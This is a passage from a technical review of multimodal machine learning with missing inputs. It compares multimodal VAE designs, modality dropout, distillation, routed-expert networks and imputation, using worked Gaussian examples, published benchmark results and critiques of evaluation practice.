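| Mixture of products (MoPoE-VAE) | 0.67 ± 0.48 | 1 ± 0.71 |

With perfect encoders, all the designs handle the missing image correctly. The mixtures do badly when nothing is missing, because half of the MMVAE's samples come from the text encoder, which doesn't take the image as input.

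A mixture also does not become more certain as evidence accumulates. With ten independent texts, each as noisy as the first and each with a value of 2, the correct answer is 1.82 ± 0.30, which the product gives. The mixture averages ten identical distributions, so it still returns 1 ± 0.71. Suzuki and Matsuo regard this as the main disadvantage of mixtures, since adding encoders never yields a sharper distribution than the encoders give separately. They also describe mmJSD, a variant that keeps the mixture but replaces the Kullback–Leibler term with a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much several distributions differ. In its developers' tests, mmJSD was better than the MVAE and the MMVAE at generating one modality from another.

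### Why a product needs training on subsets

Training on complete cases determines the product of the experts but doesn't ensure that each expert is correct. As Wu and Goodman point out, many different sets of normal distributions have the same product.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the image expert has mean 2x and precision 50, and the text expert has mean w/51 and precision 51. Combined with the prior, they give a mean of (100x + w)/102 and a precision of 102, which is exactly right whenever both inputs are present. If the image is missing and w = 2, the text expert and the prior give 0.04 ± 0.14. This is almost the same collapse as in the joint encoder, even though this model properly omits the missing input instead of using a placeholder.

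Wu and Goodman therefore train on incomplete versions of each complete case. Every update adds up the evidence lower bound for all the inputs together, the bound for each input alone, and the bounds for k random subsets:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,\dots,x_M)+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(X_j).$$

With 19 modalities and k = 1, this means 21 terms instead of more than half a million. It resembles modality dropout in classifiers, except that each term scores only the reconstruction of inputs in its own subset. Like TELBO, it therefore doesn't reward an encoder for predicting missing inputs.

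Training on subsets also helps when one expert is much sharper than the others. Suzuki and Matsuo warn that such an expert dominates the product, so the less precise experts may train poorly. In the Gaussian example, an error of 1 in the text expert's mean lowers the bound by about 0.005 nats on complete cases, where the image outweighs the text, but by 0.25 nats on text alone. Training on text alone therefore penalises the same mistake 51 times as heavily.

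Letting the sharpest expert dominate is appropriate when its precision is justified, as it is for the image here, but dangerous when that expert is confidently wrong. If a camera fault led the image expert to return −3 with its usual precision, the product would be −2.92 ± 0.10, and changing the text would shift it by only a few hundredths. A mixture would still draw half its samples from the text encoder. An encoder that accepts any subset also needs correct information about which inputs are present. If the system fails to detect that the image is missing and passes zeros to the image expert, the product is again confidently wrong, returning 0.02 ± 0.10, exactly as the joint encoder did.

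The MVAE roughly matched JMVAE-kl with about half the parameters. The estimated log-probability of an MNIST image given its label was −88.6 for the MVAE and −88.7 for JMVAE-kl, and the figures on CelebA were −6,235 and −6,231. According to the caption of Wu and Goodman's table, z was sampled from the encoder that receives the image, so these figures mostly compare the decoders and are weak evidence about how the models handle missing images.

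The design can also learn from incomplete records, since it can use whatever terms a record allows. Wu and Goodman treated English and Vietnamese as two modalities and trained on 113,000 sentence pairs. When they split up all but 1% of the pairs, the model assigned test sentences almost as high a likelihood as it did with every pair intact, although many of its translations were unfaithful.

### A limit on mixtures

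Multimodal VAEs generate worse images than ordinary VAEs trained on images alone, even though they have more information to learn from. Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs*, traced this to the way mixtures train. A mixture must reconstruct *all* the modalities from a z that it inferred from only some of them. They proved that, for data with discrete values such as pixels,

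$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X)\big]\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal S}+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\sum_{A}\omega_A\,H\big(X_{\text{rest}}\mid X_A\big).$$

L_S is the objective that the mixture maximises, and ω_A is the weight on subset A. H is a conditional entropy, which measures the information in the remaining modalities that subset A can't supply. The shortfall Δ depends only on the data and the weights, so neither a larger network nor longer training can reduce it.

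In the earlier task with ten equally common dog breeds, suppose the photograph conveys only the breed. The photograph's entropy given the word "dog" is then 2.30 nats, and the word's entropy given the photograph is zero. A mixture with equal weights therefore falls at least 1.15 nats short. Δ is far larger for real photographs, in which almost every pixel varies in ways that a caption doesn't specify.

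The theorem is about how well the model fits the data and doesn't directly describe the posterior for text alone. But the same training term also distorts that posterior because, like BiVCCA, it rewards the text encoder for reconstructing an image it wasn't given. In the Gaussian example, with the decoders held at their true noise levels, the objective that Daunhawer and colleagues analyse would train the text encoder to return 1 ± 0.10, not the 1 ± 0.71 listed for mixtures in the table above. If the decoders are trained too, they can compensate by making vaguer predictions, which probably explains some of the blur.

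Daunhawer and colleagues trained more than 400 models to test the prediction. They measured image quality by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Their main dataset, PolyMNIST, has five image modalities that show the same digit on different backgrounds. The best mixtures scored more than 60 points worse than ordinary VAEs on PolyMNIST, and about 30 points worse on photographs of birds with captions. Quality generally fell as the researchers added modalities, as the theory predicts when each new modality has enough information of its own.

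The MVAE reached the quality of ordinary VAEs because a single product over all the inputs makes the theorem's Δ zero. But Daunhawer and colleagues used a version without training on subsets, which is meant to prepare the model for missing inputs. Wu and Goodman had warned that without this training, the experts would not work properly on their own. This version was also worse than the mixtures at *coherence*, which is how often an image generated from the other modalities shows the right digit.

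Translated-PolyMNIST changes the data only slightly, by making the digits smaller and placing them at random positions, but none of the models could generate the right digit from the other modalities. Most of their images contained no digit. An average of many sevens still looks like a seven if they are all in the same place, but it is a grey smear if they are scattered across the picture. Given captions of birds, the models also failed to generate images that were both realistic and faithful to the text. Earlier successes on the bird dataset had used precomputed image features instead of real photographs.

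To get around the limit, Daunhawer and colleagues suggest giving each decoder extra information about its own modality, so that the shared z doesn't have to carry the details. They also suggest using an objective that doesn't require exact reconstruction of unseen inputs. Their proof doesn't apply to models that train no encoder through a mixture, including JMVAE-kl and its successors.

### Improving the joint encoder first

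Oshima, Suzuki and Matsuo (2024), in *Enhancing Unimodal Latent Representations in Multimodal VAEs through Iterative Amortized Inference*, return to separate encoders and try to give them a better target. A single-input encoder trained to match a joint encoder also copies its amortisation gap. They replace the joint encoder's one-pass answer with a short search:

1. Encode one modality, such as the text, to get a first mean and standard deviation for z.
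2. Compute how the evidence lower bound for *all* the modalities would change if these values changed.
3. Pass those gradients to a trained update network, which outputs a better mean and standard deviation.
4. Repeat for eight rounds.
5. Train a plain text encoder to match the result.

The search requires every modality, so it happens only during training. The trained text encoder needs only the text and a single pass. The divergence in step 5 takes its arguments in the same order as in JMVAE-kl, so the encoder again learns an average over the images that accompany each text.

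They compared this with a MoPoE-VAE and with single-input encoders aligned to an ordinary product of experts. One dataset combined MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and the written names of the digits, and the other was the set of captioned bird images.

| Images generated from text | MoPoE-VAE | Aligned encoders | Aligned after iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FID | 209.5 | 49.0 | 40.3 |
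| MNIST, right digit | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| House numbers, FID | 215.8 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| House numbers, right digit | 27.0% | 77.7% | 84.9% |
| Birds, FID | 326.0 | 268.2 | 207.1 |

Most of the improvement on digits comes from replacing the mixture with separate encoders, while the search adds less. The mixture's results on MNIST also show how an average can mislead. Its digits were almost always recognisable, but their FID was very poor. On house numbers, which vary much more in colour and layout, the mixture usually failed to show the right digit.

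The results for birds are less encouraging than the fall in FID suggests. Oshima and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the latent codes inferred from a photograph and from its caption, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.029 with the search and 0.030 without it. Values this close to zero suggest that the encoder recovers very little of what the two inputs share, although even an ideal caption encoder would score well below 1 because a caption leaves out most of the picture. The tables give single figures without error bars, and the work comes from the same research group that reported the original collapse.

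### Replacing the normal distribution with a diffusion model

*ShaLa* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the restricted shape of the posterior and the *prior-hole problem*, the mismatch between the prior and the codes of real cases that made TELBO's samples less reliable.

ShaLa trains in two stages. The first is essentially a joint VAE. A separate network extracts features from each modality, and further layers merge them into one normal distribution over z. Like the original joint VAE, this stage can't handle a missing input. The second stage trains a *diffusion model* on the latent codes from the first. Training adds noise to each code in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. During training, this network also receives the features of one randomly chosen modality, or sometimes none. At prediction time, the diffusion model starts from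 pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the features of an available input.

If the diffusion model learns well, its samples for a given text follow the joint encoder's posterior averaged over the matching images. JMVAE-kl has the same target, but the diffusion model can represent separate clusters without filling the space between them. Each sample takes many denoising steps instead of a single forward pass, though the steps take relatively little compute because they operate on a short list of latent numbers rather than on pixels.

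Cui and colleagues report better coherence and image quality than earlier multimodal VAEs, and extend the method to objects seen from 16 viewpoints, treating each viewpoint as a modality. Several other recent models keep the older encoders but change the prior, for example by giving each modality its own latent variables or encouraging the shared codes to form clusters.

A product of experts that includes the prior is well defined for every subset of inputs, although Cui and colleagues describe products of experts as ill-defined when a modality is missing. Its weakness is that the experts may be badly trained. ShaLa has a similar weakness because its second stage trains on one modality at a time, which directly prepares the model for cases where only one input remains. If 15 of the 16 views are still available, that stage does not train the model to combine them.

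## Does removing inputs during training make a network robust?

The MVAE learned to handle missing inputs by training on random subsets of each complete case. *Modality dropout* applies the same idea to networks that predict a label. It can recover most of the avoidable loss, though it often slightly reduces accuracy on complete inputs. Many elaborate designs build on it, but there is only weak evidence that they improve on a simple network trained with missing inputs.

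### The procedure

1. Take a complete training case, such as a photograph, a text and the target label y.
2. Sample a mask, which is one random on/off switch per modality.
3. Replace each modality that is switched off with a placeholder, such as zeros or a learned token. In a transformer, the alternative is to block attention to it.
4. Run the network and compute the loss against the same target y.
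5. Update the weights, and draw a new mask the next time this case comes up.

*ModDrop* (2015), an early version of this training method for gesture recognition, dropped each modality independently, with its own probability. *A unified representation network for segmentation with missing modalities* (2019) samples the number of modalities to drop, k, with a probability proportional to θᵏ for some θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.5 and at most three of four inputs can be dropped, 8 in 15 training cases keep all four inputs and only 1 in 15 keeps a single input.

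### Why it should work

Let S be the set of inputs that a mask leaves in place, x_S their values, and π(S) the probability of that mask. Training minimises

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x_S,S)\big].$$

For each set S of available inputs, the best possible prediction is the true p(y | x_S). In the dog-breed task, the network receives the word "dog" with a blank photograph many times during training, and the target breed varies, so it learns to return 10% for each breed. The averaging happens during training, as it does in the encoders trained on subsets.

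The best prediction from a subset of inputs doesn't depend on how often that subset appears during training, as long as it appears at all. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the drop rate therefore wouldn't matter. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) describes dropout in general as training a family of predictors, one for each mask, that share weights.

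Sharing weights between complete and incomplete inputs increases error unless the network is flexible enough to treat the two cases differently. In the Gaussian example, where the image is far more precise than the text, the correct weight on the text is 1/102 when the image is present and 1/2 when it is missing. A linear network must use the same weight in both cases. If the developer replaces the image with zero half the time during training, the best compromise is a weight of 0.34. The mean squared error without the image falls from 0.98 to 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.50, but the error with both inputs rises from 0.010 to 0.117. A network that also receives the mask, and can use it to change its weight on the text, reaches the minimum error in both cases.

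### What goes wrong in practice

Real networks show a milder form of this trade-off. *AffectVerse* (2026) reports it for an emotion-recognition model. Without dropout, the missing-modality gap was 5.12 points. A drop rate of 0.15 shrank the gap by 63%, to about 1.9 points, and lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 0.30 shrank the gap to 0.66 points but lowered that score by 1.95. If all these figures are percentage points on the same scale, the score with missing inputs rose by about 2.7 points at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher one, so the higher rate narrowed the gap further only by making the network worse on complete inputs.

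Some subsets are also too rare to learn from. Suppose a system has 19 sensors and training drops each one independently with a probability of 0.15. Only about one in 800 trillion training examples would leave just one particular sensor, so the network has to generalise to that pattern from others. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) tested several methods on data from 19 sensors, and performance hardly changed until five were missing, probably because the sensors overlap. The methods' performance differed much more as further sensors went missing.

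The share of inputs dropped in training may differ from the share missing in use. In *MuteBench* (2026), the network Maestro was trained with at most 40% dropout, and its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.956 on complete inputs to 0.864 when 50% were missing. Some of that fall must come from the lost information, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

Random masks also train the network to treat a missing input as uninformative, which is wrong when, for example, a cancer patient has no biopsy result because they were too frail for the procedure.

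Dropout can help even when the training data already have gaps. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) tested networks on incomplete medical data. With dropout, balanced accuracy was 0.45 when all training cases were complete and 0.44 when only a quarter were, while accuracy with standard training fell to 0.38 when only a quarter were complete. A competing method, HAM, was more accurate than dropout in both conditions (0.49 and 0.46), though its accuracy dropped more between them. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that the benefit of dropout varies substantially across architectures and datasets.

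### An early test that went badly

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known negative result in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*. They used ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words together. One of their datasets was UPMC Food-101, which contains about 90,000 food photographs in 101 categories, with text from the same web pages.

A ViLT trained on complete image-text pairs had an accuracy of 91.9% when tested with both inputs and 65.9% when 70% of the test cases had no text. The other 30% still had their text. If the network got 91.9% of those right, it got only about 55% of the cases without text right, and its scores at other missing rates give the same estimate. A ViLT trained and tested on images alone scored 71.5%, so the avoidable loss on cases without text was about 17 points.

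Their remedy trains ViLT on three tasks at once, with a separate output token for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{img+txt}}.$$

Attention masks prevent the image-only token from drawing on the text, and the text-only token from drawing on the image. A search procedure also chooses the layer at which the modalities start to interact. When 30% of test cases included text, accuracy on Food-101 rose from 65.9% to 77.5%. On MM-IMDb, a task of predicting film genres from posters and plot descriptions, the score when 10% of test cases included text was 37.3 with the masks and 23.0 without them, about the same as with no remedy. This suggests that training on subsets helps only if the network has no access to the missing input.

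This is a thorough form of training on subsets, but Ma and colleagues also reported that simply training on incomplete cases "does not work". They trained ViLT with text for only 30% of the training cases and tested it under the same conditions. They compared its score of 44.3 on Food-101 with 65.9 for images alone and 77.5 for their own method.

That test is poor evidence against modality dropout. The 65.9 is actually the score of the network trained on complete pairs, and the paper's image-only result is 71.5. The same substitution affects the other two datasets, where plain training did beat the correct image-only baselines (40.4 against 35.0 on MM-IMDb, and 59.7 against 56.3 on Hateful Memes). The comparison was also unequal because plain training permanently lost 70% of the texts, while the three-task network trained on all of them. Modality dropout would instead hide a text on one pass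 and use it on another.

The score of 44.3 is also too low to reflect a limit of removing inputs during training, and something probably went wrong when that network was trained. It received every training image, so it could have scored about 71.5 by ignoring the text. *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities* (Saeed, Nawaz and colleagues, 2024) lists another group's result of 66.3 for ViLT with the same proportions of missing text.

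Switching to an image-only network whenever the text is missing would score 77.6 on Food-101 (0.3 × 91.9 + 0.7 × 71.5), 0.1 points more than the three-task network. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their training only ensures that the network performs no worse than one using a single modality. Dropout becomes more attractive as the number of inputs grows, because switching requires a separate network for every subset.

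### Shared features and shared networks

*ShaSpec* gives each modality its own encoder and adds one encoder that all modalities share. Extra loss terms push the two kinds of encoder to learn different features. When an input is missing, the network uses the shared encoder to help generate the missing features from the remaining inputs. Li, Chen and Han (2025) tested ShaSpec on Food-101 in *SimMLM*, and it scored 69.2% with images alone, 86.6% with text alone and 92.7% with both. They note that the shared encoder has to suit every modality, which is awkward when the inputs are as different as images and lab results.

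Saeed and colleagues go further with *SRMM*, which passes every modality through the same small network. Its inputs are features that CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, has extracted. During training, the network receives a case's image features or its text features, never the two merged. At prediction time, SRMM averages its outputs for whichever modalities are available.

The table compares accuracy on Food-101 when 30% of test cases include text. The scores for switching are calculated from the published accuracies of the separate networks.

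| Method | Pretrained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete pairs | ViLT | 65.9% |
| Three-task training | ViLT | 77.5% |
| Switching to an image-only network | ViLT | 77.6% |
| Two-branch network, trained on complete pairs | CLIP | 81.8% |
| SRMM | CLIP | 84.8% |
| Switching to an image-only network | CLIP | 85.5% |

Much of SRMM's lead over the ViLT methods comes from CLIP. A classifier that uses only CLIP's image features scores 81.7%, about ten points more than ViLT on images alone. The two-branch network is a better comparison because it uses the same features as SRMM. Without text, the two-branch network scored 76.8% and SRMM scored 82.0%, so SRMM avoided the drop below the image-only classifier but did not noticeably exceed it. The difference was much larger on VoxCeleb1, where the task is to identify speakers from face and voice. Without the voice, the two-branch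 network scored 38.9% and SRMM scored 84.7%.

Saeed and colleagues credit the shared weights for SRMM's advantage, but SRMM also trained on one modality at a time, while the two-branch network trained only on complete pairs. Testing a two-branch network with modality dropout would show which of these matters, but they don't report such a test. SRMM's advantage also depends on which input is scarce. When only 30% of cases had images, in both training and testing, SRMM scored 79.9% on Food-101, compared with 86.2% for the prompts described next.

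### Prompts for missing inputs

Lee, Tsai and colleagues proposed *missing-aware prompts* in 2023. In *Rethinking Efficient Mixture-of-Experts for Remote Sensing Modality-Missing Classification*, Gao, Qu and Dong (2026) explain that each pattern of missing inputs has its own small set of learned vectors, which the network receives along with the case. Like a mask, this prompt indicates which inputs are real. Training adjusts less than 1% of the parameters.

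According to figures Saeed and colleagues list, prompts raised ViLT's accuracy on Food-101 from 66.3% to 74.5% when 30% of cases had text, and from 76.7% to 86.2% when 30% had images. On Hateful Memes, prompts lowered the score from 60.8 to 59.1 when 30% of cases had text. The number of prompts roughly doubles with each added modality, so the method suits systems with few inputs.

### Distillation from a full-input teacher

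In *distillation*, a "teacher" network receives every input, and a "student" network that receives only some of them is trained to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. The usual loss is the divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. As with the text encoder in JMVAE-kl, the student that minimizes this loss outputs the average of the teacher's distributions over the possible values of the missing inputs.

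The student therefore has the same target as under modality dropout, but its training signal can be less noisy because it learns from probabilities instead of single labels. It can also learn from complete pairs that nobody has labelled. But the averaging depends on texts repeating in the training set. If every text is unique, a large student can memorise the teacher's confident answer for each one and become overconfident on new texts. The student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes.

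Li and colleagues train the network to do at least as well with more inputs as with fewer. They deliberately avoid making its outputs for incomplete inputs match those for complete ones.

### Routed-expert networks

A *routed-expert network* contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes to a given case. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1991. In the sparse versions now common in large models, the router activates only the few highest-scoring experts. Researchers call these networks "mixtures of experts", but the networks have little to do with the mixture-of-experts posterior of the MMVAE.

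SimMLM has one expert per modality. Each expert makes its own prediction, and a gating network gives modality m a score g_m, which becomes the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{g_m}}{\sum_{j}e^{g_j}}.$$

If a modality is missing, its score is set to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero and the remaining weights still add up to 1. Training begins with each expert on its own, which prevents one modality from dominating. It then trains the experts and the gate together on randomly reduced inputs. For each case, the procedure samples a larger set of inputs and a smaller set within it, and adds the penalty

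$$\max\big(0,\;\ell_{\text{more}}-\ell_{\text{fewer}}\big),$$

which is positive only when the prediction from more inputs has the higher loss.

Li and colleagues tested SimMLM on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, with each of the 15 possible combinations of four scan types. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 100. For the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up a contrast agent, SimMLM averaged 67.2, compared with 61.6 for ShaSpec and 65.6 for MoMKE, another routed-expert network. Without the ranking penalty, SimMLM averaged 66.1.

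Some scans matter much more than others, which these averages don't show. SimMLM scored 80.4 with all four scans, 78.6 with only the contrast-enhanced scan, and 55.8 with only the other three. Much of the drop to 55.8 is probably unavoidable, since the contrast agent makes that part of the tumour stand out, but Li and colleagues don't report results for a network trained only on the other three scans. The penalty also didn't fully achieve its aim, because a smaller set of scans still gave a better outline of the tumour core than a larger one in 28% of comparisons.

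Gao and colleagues assign different roles to the experts in their network, *MaMOL*. One expert is always active, one for each modality is active when that modality is present, and a router chooses others according to the content and the pattern of missing inputs. On aerial data from Augsburg, where only 10% of cases had hyperspectral images, MaMOL scored 42.0% and three other routed-expert designs scored about 18%. But MaMOL used CLIP while those designs used ViLT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routing. A cleaner test removed these experts from MaMOL. On a simpler dataset from Trento, accuracy averaged 93.9% for this baseline and 97.2% for the full network.

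*MuteBench* found the opposite pattern when it compared six fusion architectures on nine datasets, most of them medical recordings, at two missing rates. Networks with routed experts lost the most performance in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and rate, so routing by itself evidently doesn't make a network robust. With half of the modalities missing, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.014 to 0.113. Architectures with shared and specific features generally lost less. The number of parameters had almost no relationship with robustness.

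### Do elaborate methods beat a simple baseline?

*Fusion or Confusion?* is the most careful test of whether the added machinery helps. Rheude and colleagues built a simple baseline network with one encoder per modality, followed by a transformer that attends only to the modalities present, so it needs no placeholder and generates no missing features. They used the same encoders for every method on a given dataset, tuned the baseline with 500 trial runs and then each competing method with 100 more, and kept each person's data within a single cross-validation fold.

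None of three methods for handling missing inputs reliably beat the baseline across the missing rates on about 10,000 intensive-care cases with lab results, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. The three were the reconstruction method IMDer, the projection method MMP, and ShaSpec. In the UK Biobank, a health study of nearly half a million people whose records have real gaps across 23 modalities, the areas under the ROC curve ranged only from 0.796 to 0.798 for the baseline and the three methods.

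The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The experiment that varied the missing rate compared the baseline with three other methods on one dataset, and the study excludes distillation and methods based on large-scale pretraining. In the comparison of missing-data methods on a hospital dataset with two modalities, the better version of the baseline scored 0.660, behind IMDer at 0.690 and ShaSpec at 0.686, though these differences are roughly the size of the variation between folds. The baseline's training data also had the same gaps throughout, so the study does not directly test modality dropout with new masks drawn during training.

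Its criticism of how the field runs its tests has broader support. Of the multimodal papers Rheude and colleagues surveyed, 82% included single-modality baselines, but only 21% gave error bars, 11% used cross-validation, and none tested statistical significance. They also found that IMDer's public code includes instructions to start the missing-input experiments from weights trained on the complete version of the same dataset, so the network has already learned from the inputs that are supposed to be missing.

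Such errors can be larger than the improvements that papers report. Correcting the evaluation erased one method's advantage, and Rheude and colleagues found the same two faults in the published code for two others, both evaluated on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Fixing the faults lowered the accuracy of those two methods from 77.5% to 67.3% and from 76.6% to 65.9%.

### What a fair comparison would need

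The competing networks should start from the same pretrained encoders, or the result may mostly reflect the difference between CLIP and ViLT. They should also train on the same data with the same exposure to missing inputs. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) meets part of this standard. It uses the same five random seeds, test cases and missing patterns for every method, and includes a modality-dropout baseline. But its conventional fusion networks train only on complete inputs, so beating them could just show that training with missing inputs helps, and the comparison with the dropout baseline is more informative.

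*MissMAC-Bench* (2026) defines the missing rate as the share of all inputs that are absent across the dataset. This rate doesn't specify how the missing inputs are spread across cases or whether they are the informative ones. With three modalities, a rate of one third could mean that every case lacks one input or that half the cases lack two. *MissMAC-Bench* therefore adds a protocol that removes the same modality from every case, as Sui and colleagues did with images. *MissBench* (2026) adds tests in which some modalities are missing more often than others, which it says earlier benchmarks neglected.

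Researchers should report a separate score for each subset of inputs and, when there are few enough subsets, compare it with the score of a network trained on only that subset. With two modalities, this comparison requires two extra networks, and it would show whether a new method does better than switching between separately trained networks.

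## Does reconstructing the missing input help?

A developer can generate a substitute for the missing image or its features and run the network as usual, rather than training it to work without the image. This is called *imputation*. It is often more accurate than filling the gap with zeros, but much of the published gain comes from training on incomplete cases. A single reconstruction can also make the network confident about details that nobody observed.

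### What a reconstruction can add

A reconstruction contains no new evidence about the case. Suppose a generator produces an image x̂ from the text w, perhaps with some random noise. The generator had no access to the true image, so for any quantity y that we want to predict,

$$p(y\mid w,\hat x)=p(y\mid w).$$

If the only input is the text "dog", a photograph of a poodle generated from it is no evidence that the dog is a poodle. Reconstruction doesn't change the best possible prediction, so it can't reduce the unavoidable loss.

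Reconstructing the missing input can reduce the avoidable loss, because a network trained on complete cases gets the kind of input it was trained on instead of a black photograph. The generator can also add information learned from its own training data. A hospital might have thousands of paired MRI and PET scans but confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred patients. A generator trained on all the pairs could learn how the two scans are related, which a classifier trained only on the diagnosed patients might not.

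Some systems generate the whole missing input. *Missing Modality Imagination Network for Emotion Recognition with Uncertain Missing Modalities* (Zhao, Li and Jin, 2021) describes an earlier network that produced PET scans from MRI scans to help detect Alzheimer's disease. Many methods generate only the features that an encoder would have extracted, which is easier because there are fewer numbers to predict. Others borrow features from similar cases in the training set.

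### One guess, several draws and invented findings

Suppose a patient's scan is missing, and 5% of patients with the same remaining records have a lesion that the scan would show. A generator that produces the most probable scan will produce one without a lesion for all of these patients. A classifier that is accurate on real scans will then assign each of them a probability of almost 100% of being healthy.

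A generator that draws one random scan per patient shows a lesion in 5% of patients, but those patients are no more likely to be ill than the others. On average, 95% of the lesions it shows are invented, and it misses 95% of the real ones. If the system instead draws many scans for each patient and averages the classifier's outputs, as in marginalisation, every patient gets the correct risk of 5%.

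A single scan leaves out the variation between plausible scans, like the best single guess in the Gaussian example.

Invented findings are especially dangerous if a doctor looks at the generated scan, because a realistic invented lesion looks like a measured one. Methods that generate only features, rather than a scan, avoid this risk, but nobody can inspect their output for mistakes.

### When a constant is enough

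The joint VAEs, which were trained only on complete pairs, failed when zeros replaced the missing image. This is consistent with a proof that almost any placeholder allows optimal prediction, because the proof applies to predictors trained on data whose gaps have already been filled.

The general theorem in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* covers almost every smooth rule for filling gaps, including inserting a constant, and applies no matter how many inputs can go missing.

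The proof relies on the predictor being able to distinguish filled cases from complete ones. If there are two inputs and zero replaces the second whenever it is missing, all the filled cases lie on one line in the plane. When the second input is a continuous measurement, complete cases almost never fall exactly on that line, so the predictor can use one rule on the line and another everywhere else.

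In the Gaussian example, the optimal predictor returns w/2 when the image reading x is exactly 0 and (100x + w)/102 otherwise. For w = 2, its output jumps from about 0.02 to 1 at x = 0. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate this jump, and they may need a lot of data to learn to do so. Adding a mask makes the task much easier.

Perfect best guesses don't solve the problem either. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the target is x₁² + x₂². If x₂ is missing, the best guess for it is ρx₁. Substituting this into the formula gives x₁² + ρ²x₁², but the correct average is

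$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_1]=x_1^2+\rho^2x_1^2+(1-\rho^2).$$

With ρ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.75 too low in every case. In general, the error is roughly half the curvature of the function times the variance of the missing input given the others. It is zero for a linear function and small if the remaining inputs almost determine the missing one.

Retraining the predictor on the best guesses can remove this error, but the optimal predictor then has to be discontinuous again, because its output for a complete case very close to the point (x₁, ρx₁) must be 0.75 lower than its output for a filled case at that point.

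Experiments in the same paper suggest that this matters less in practice than in theory. They used 50 correlated inputs, half of them missing, and 100,000 training cases. An ordinary network trained with the best possible guesses for the missing values came close to optimal performance in every setting. The true function, applied to the same guesses without retraining, did badly when it varied sharply and the inputs were weakly correlated. A network that learned to fill in the missing values and make the prediction together did best among the methods that could be used in practice.

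Filling gaps with a constant also works better or worse depending on why the values are missing. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) considers a target that depends linearly on a single input. If the input goes missing completely at random, filling the gaps with its average and fitting a linear model is optimal. If the highest values go missing instead, the average is the wrong value to insert. A more flexible predictor can partly make up for this, but it needs many more training cases.

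### Predicting the missing features

Zhao, Li and Jin's network, MMIN, recognises emotions from a speaker's voice, face and words. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder for each modality on complete cases.
2. Make six incomplete versions of each training case, one for every way of removing one or two modalities, with zeros in the empty slots.
3. Encode what remains and pass it through a chain of five small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and expand it again. Each one adds a correction, and together they predict the features of the missing modalities.
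4. Use a second chain to predict the original features back from the reconstructed ones.
5. Classify the emotion from the compressed vectors inside the first chain.

Training minimises the classification loss plus 0.1 times the squared error of each chain. At prediction time, the system needs only the first chain and the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues tested MMIN on IEMOCAP, a set of 5,531 recorded clips from two-person conversations, each labelled with one of four emotions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four emotions. The last row gives results for a separate network trained on each combination of inputs, and the average in that row was calculated from the published scores.

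| Network | All three inputs | Average over six incomplete combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete cases only | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| Same network, also trained on incomplete cases | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| MMIN | 78.1% | 65.2% |
| Separate network for each combination | 77.8% | 64.6% |

About three-quarters of MMIN's improvement over the first network came from training on incomplete cases. MMIN did slightly better on average than switching between separate networks, a demanding comparison, but it did worse when only the words, or only the words and the voice, were available. Replacing the chain with a plain autoencoder lowered MMIN's average to 63.7%.

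MMIN's classifier uses only the compressed vectors from which the network produces the reconstructed features, not the features themselves. Any benefit of reconstruction here therefore comes from training those vectors better, not from replacing the missing input with a realistic substitute.

### Borrowing from other cases

A generator needs complete cases to learn from, but these are sometimes scarce. *SMIL* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studied datasets in which up to 90% of the training cases lacked an input. Its method groups the known features of that input into clusters and reconstructs the missing features as a weighted sum of the cluster centres. A second network adds learned noise to the main network's features so that the main network doesn't rely too heavily on poor reconstructions.

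On the film-genre task MM-IMDb, they compared this with an autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which both reconstructed the missing text from the poster. The scores are F1.

| Method | 10% of films have text | 20% of films have text |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 44.5 | 50.9 |
| GAN | 45.0 | 51.1 |
| SMIL | 49.2 | 54.1 |

A network trained on posters alone scored 47.6, so when only 10% of films had text, reconstructing the missing text with either ordinary generator was worse than ignoring text altogether. The same happened on a task with images and sounds of digits, where sounds were available for 20% of the training cases and none of the test cases. The two generators were about 3.4 points less accurate than a network trained on images alone, while SMIL was 3.3 points more accurate.

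However, SMIL's success is weak evidence that accurate reconstruction helps. The weights on the cluster centres are random with a fixed average, and the poster determines only how much they vary, so every film gets the same reconstructed text features on average. Without the learned noise, SMIL scored 46.9 with 10% of texts, slightly below the network that used only posters. The noise therefore seems to matter at least as much as the reconstruction.

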